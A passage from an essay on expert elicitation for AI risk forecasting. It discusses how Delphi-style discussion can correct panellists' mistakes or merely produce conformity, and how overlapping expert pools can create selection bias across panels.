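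A good reply is that discussion removes errors. An expert who overlooked the baseline can learn of it from a colleague, and experts who understood a question differently can discover the difference. Saeri and colleagues chose the Delphi method partly to remove such artificial disagreement, and kept the answers anonymous to limit the pressure to conform. The gap between the two laboratories' earthquake estimates shrank in a similar way, and the revised estimates are preferable to the originals.

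Moving towards the group is an improvement when it corrects an expert's mistake or misreading. When the expert disagrees with the group, it is an improvement only if the group has the better argument. In the ransomware workshop, some experts thought that AI would bring in new criminals, while others thought that the real barrier was joining an established gang (one gang had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin). If an expert had given way on this point without hearing a new fact, the panel would have become more homogeneous but no better informed.

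Panellists' written reasons are the best guide to whether they revised an estimate to correct a mistake or to defer to the others. Someone who writes "I had missed the baseline" is correcting a mistake, whereas someone who writes "I moved closer to the others" is only deferring, although that can be sensible for a person who knows little about the subject. Organisers can make the difference visible by keeping the private first-round answers, asking for a reason with every revision, and publishing the pooled figure from before and after the discussion. If some of the questions will resolve soon, they can also check which pooled figure was more accurate.

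*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study that led to the cyber model, suggests more participants, longer discussion or extra rounds as improvements. More discussion would probably remove more mistakes, but more participants would reduce selection bias only if they were recruited from somewhere new, and the pool of specialists is small. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on the cyber model, is also one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, most of whom joined it as panellists. When two panels draw on the same circle of people, selection bias can produce agreement between the panels as well as within each one.
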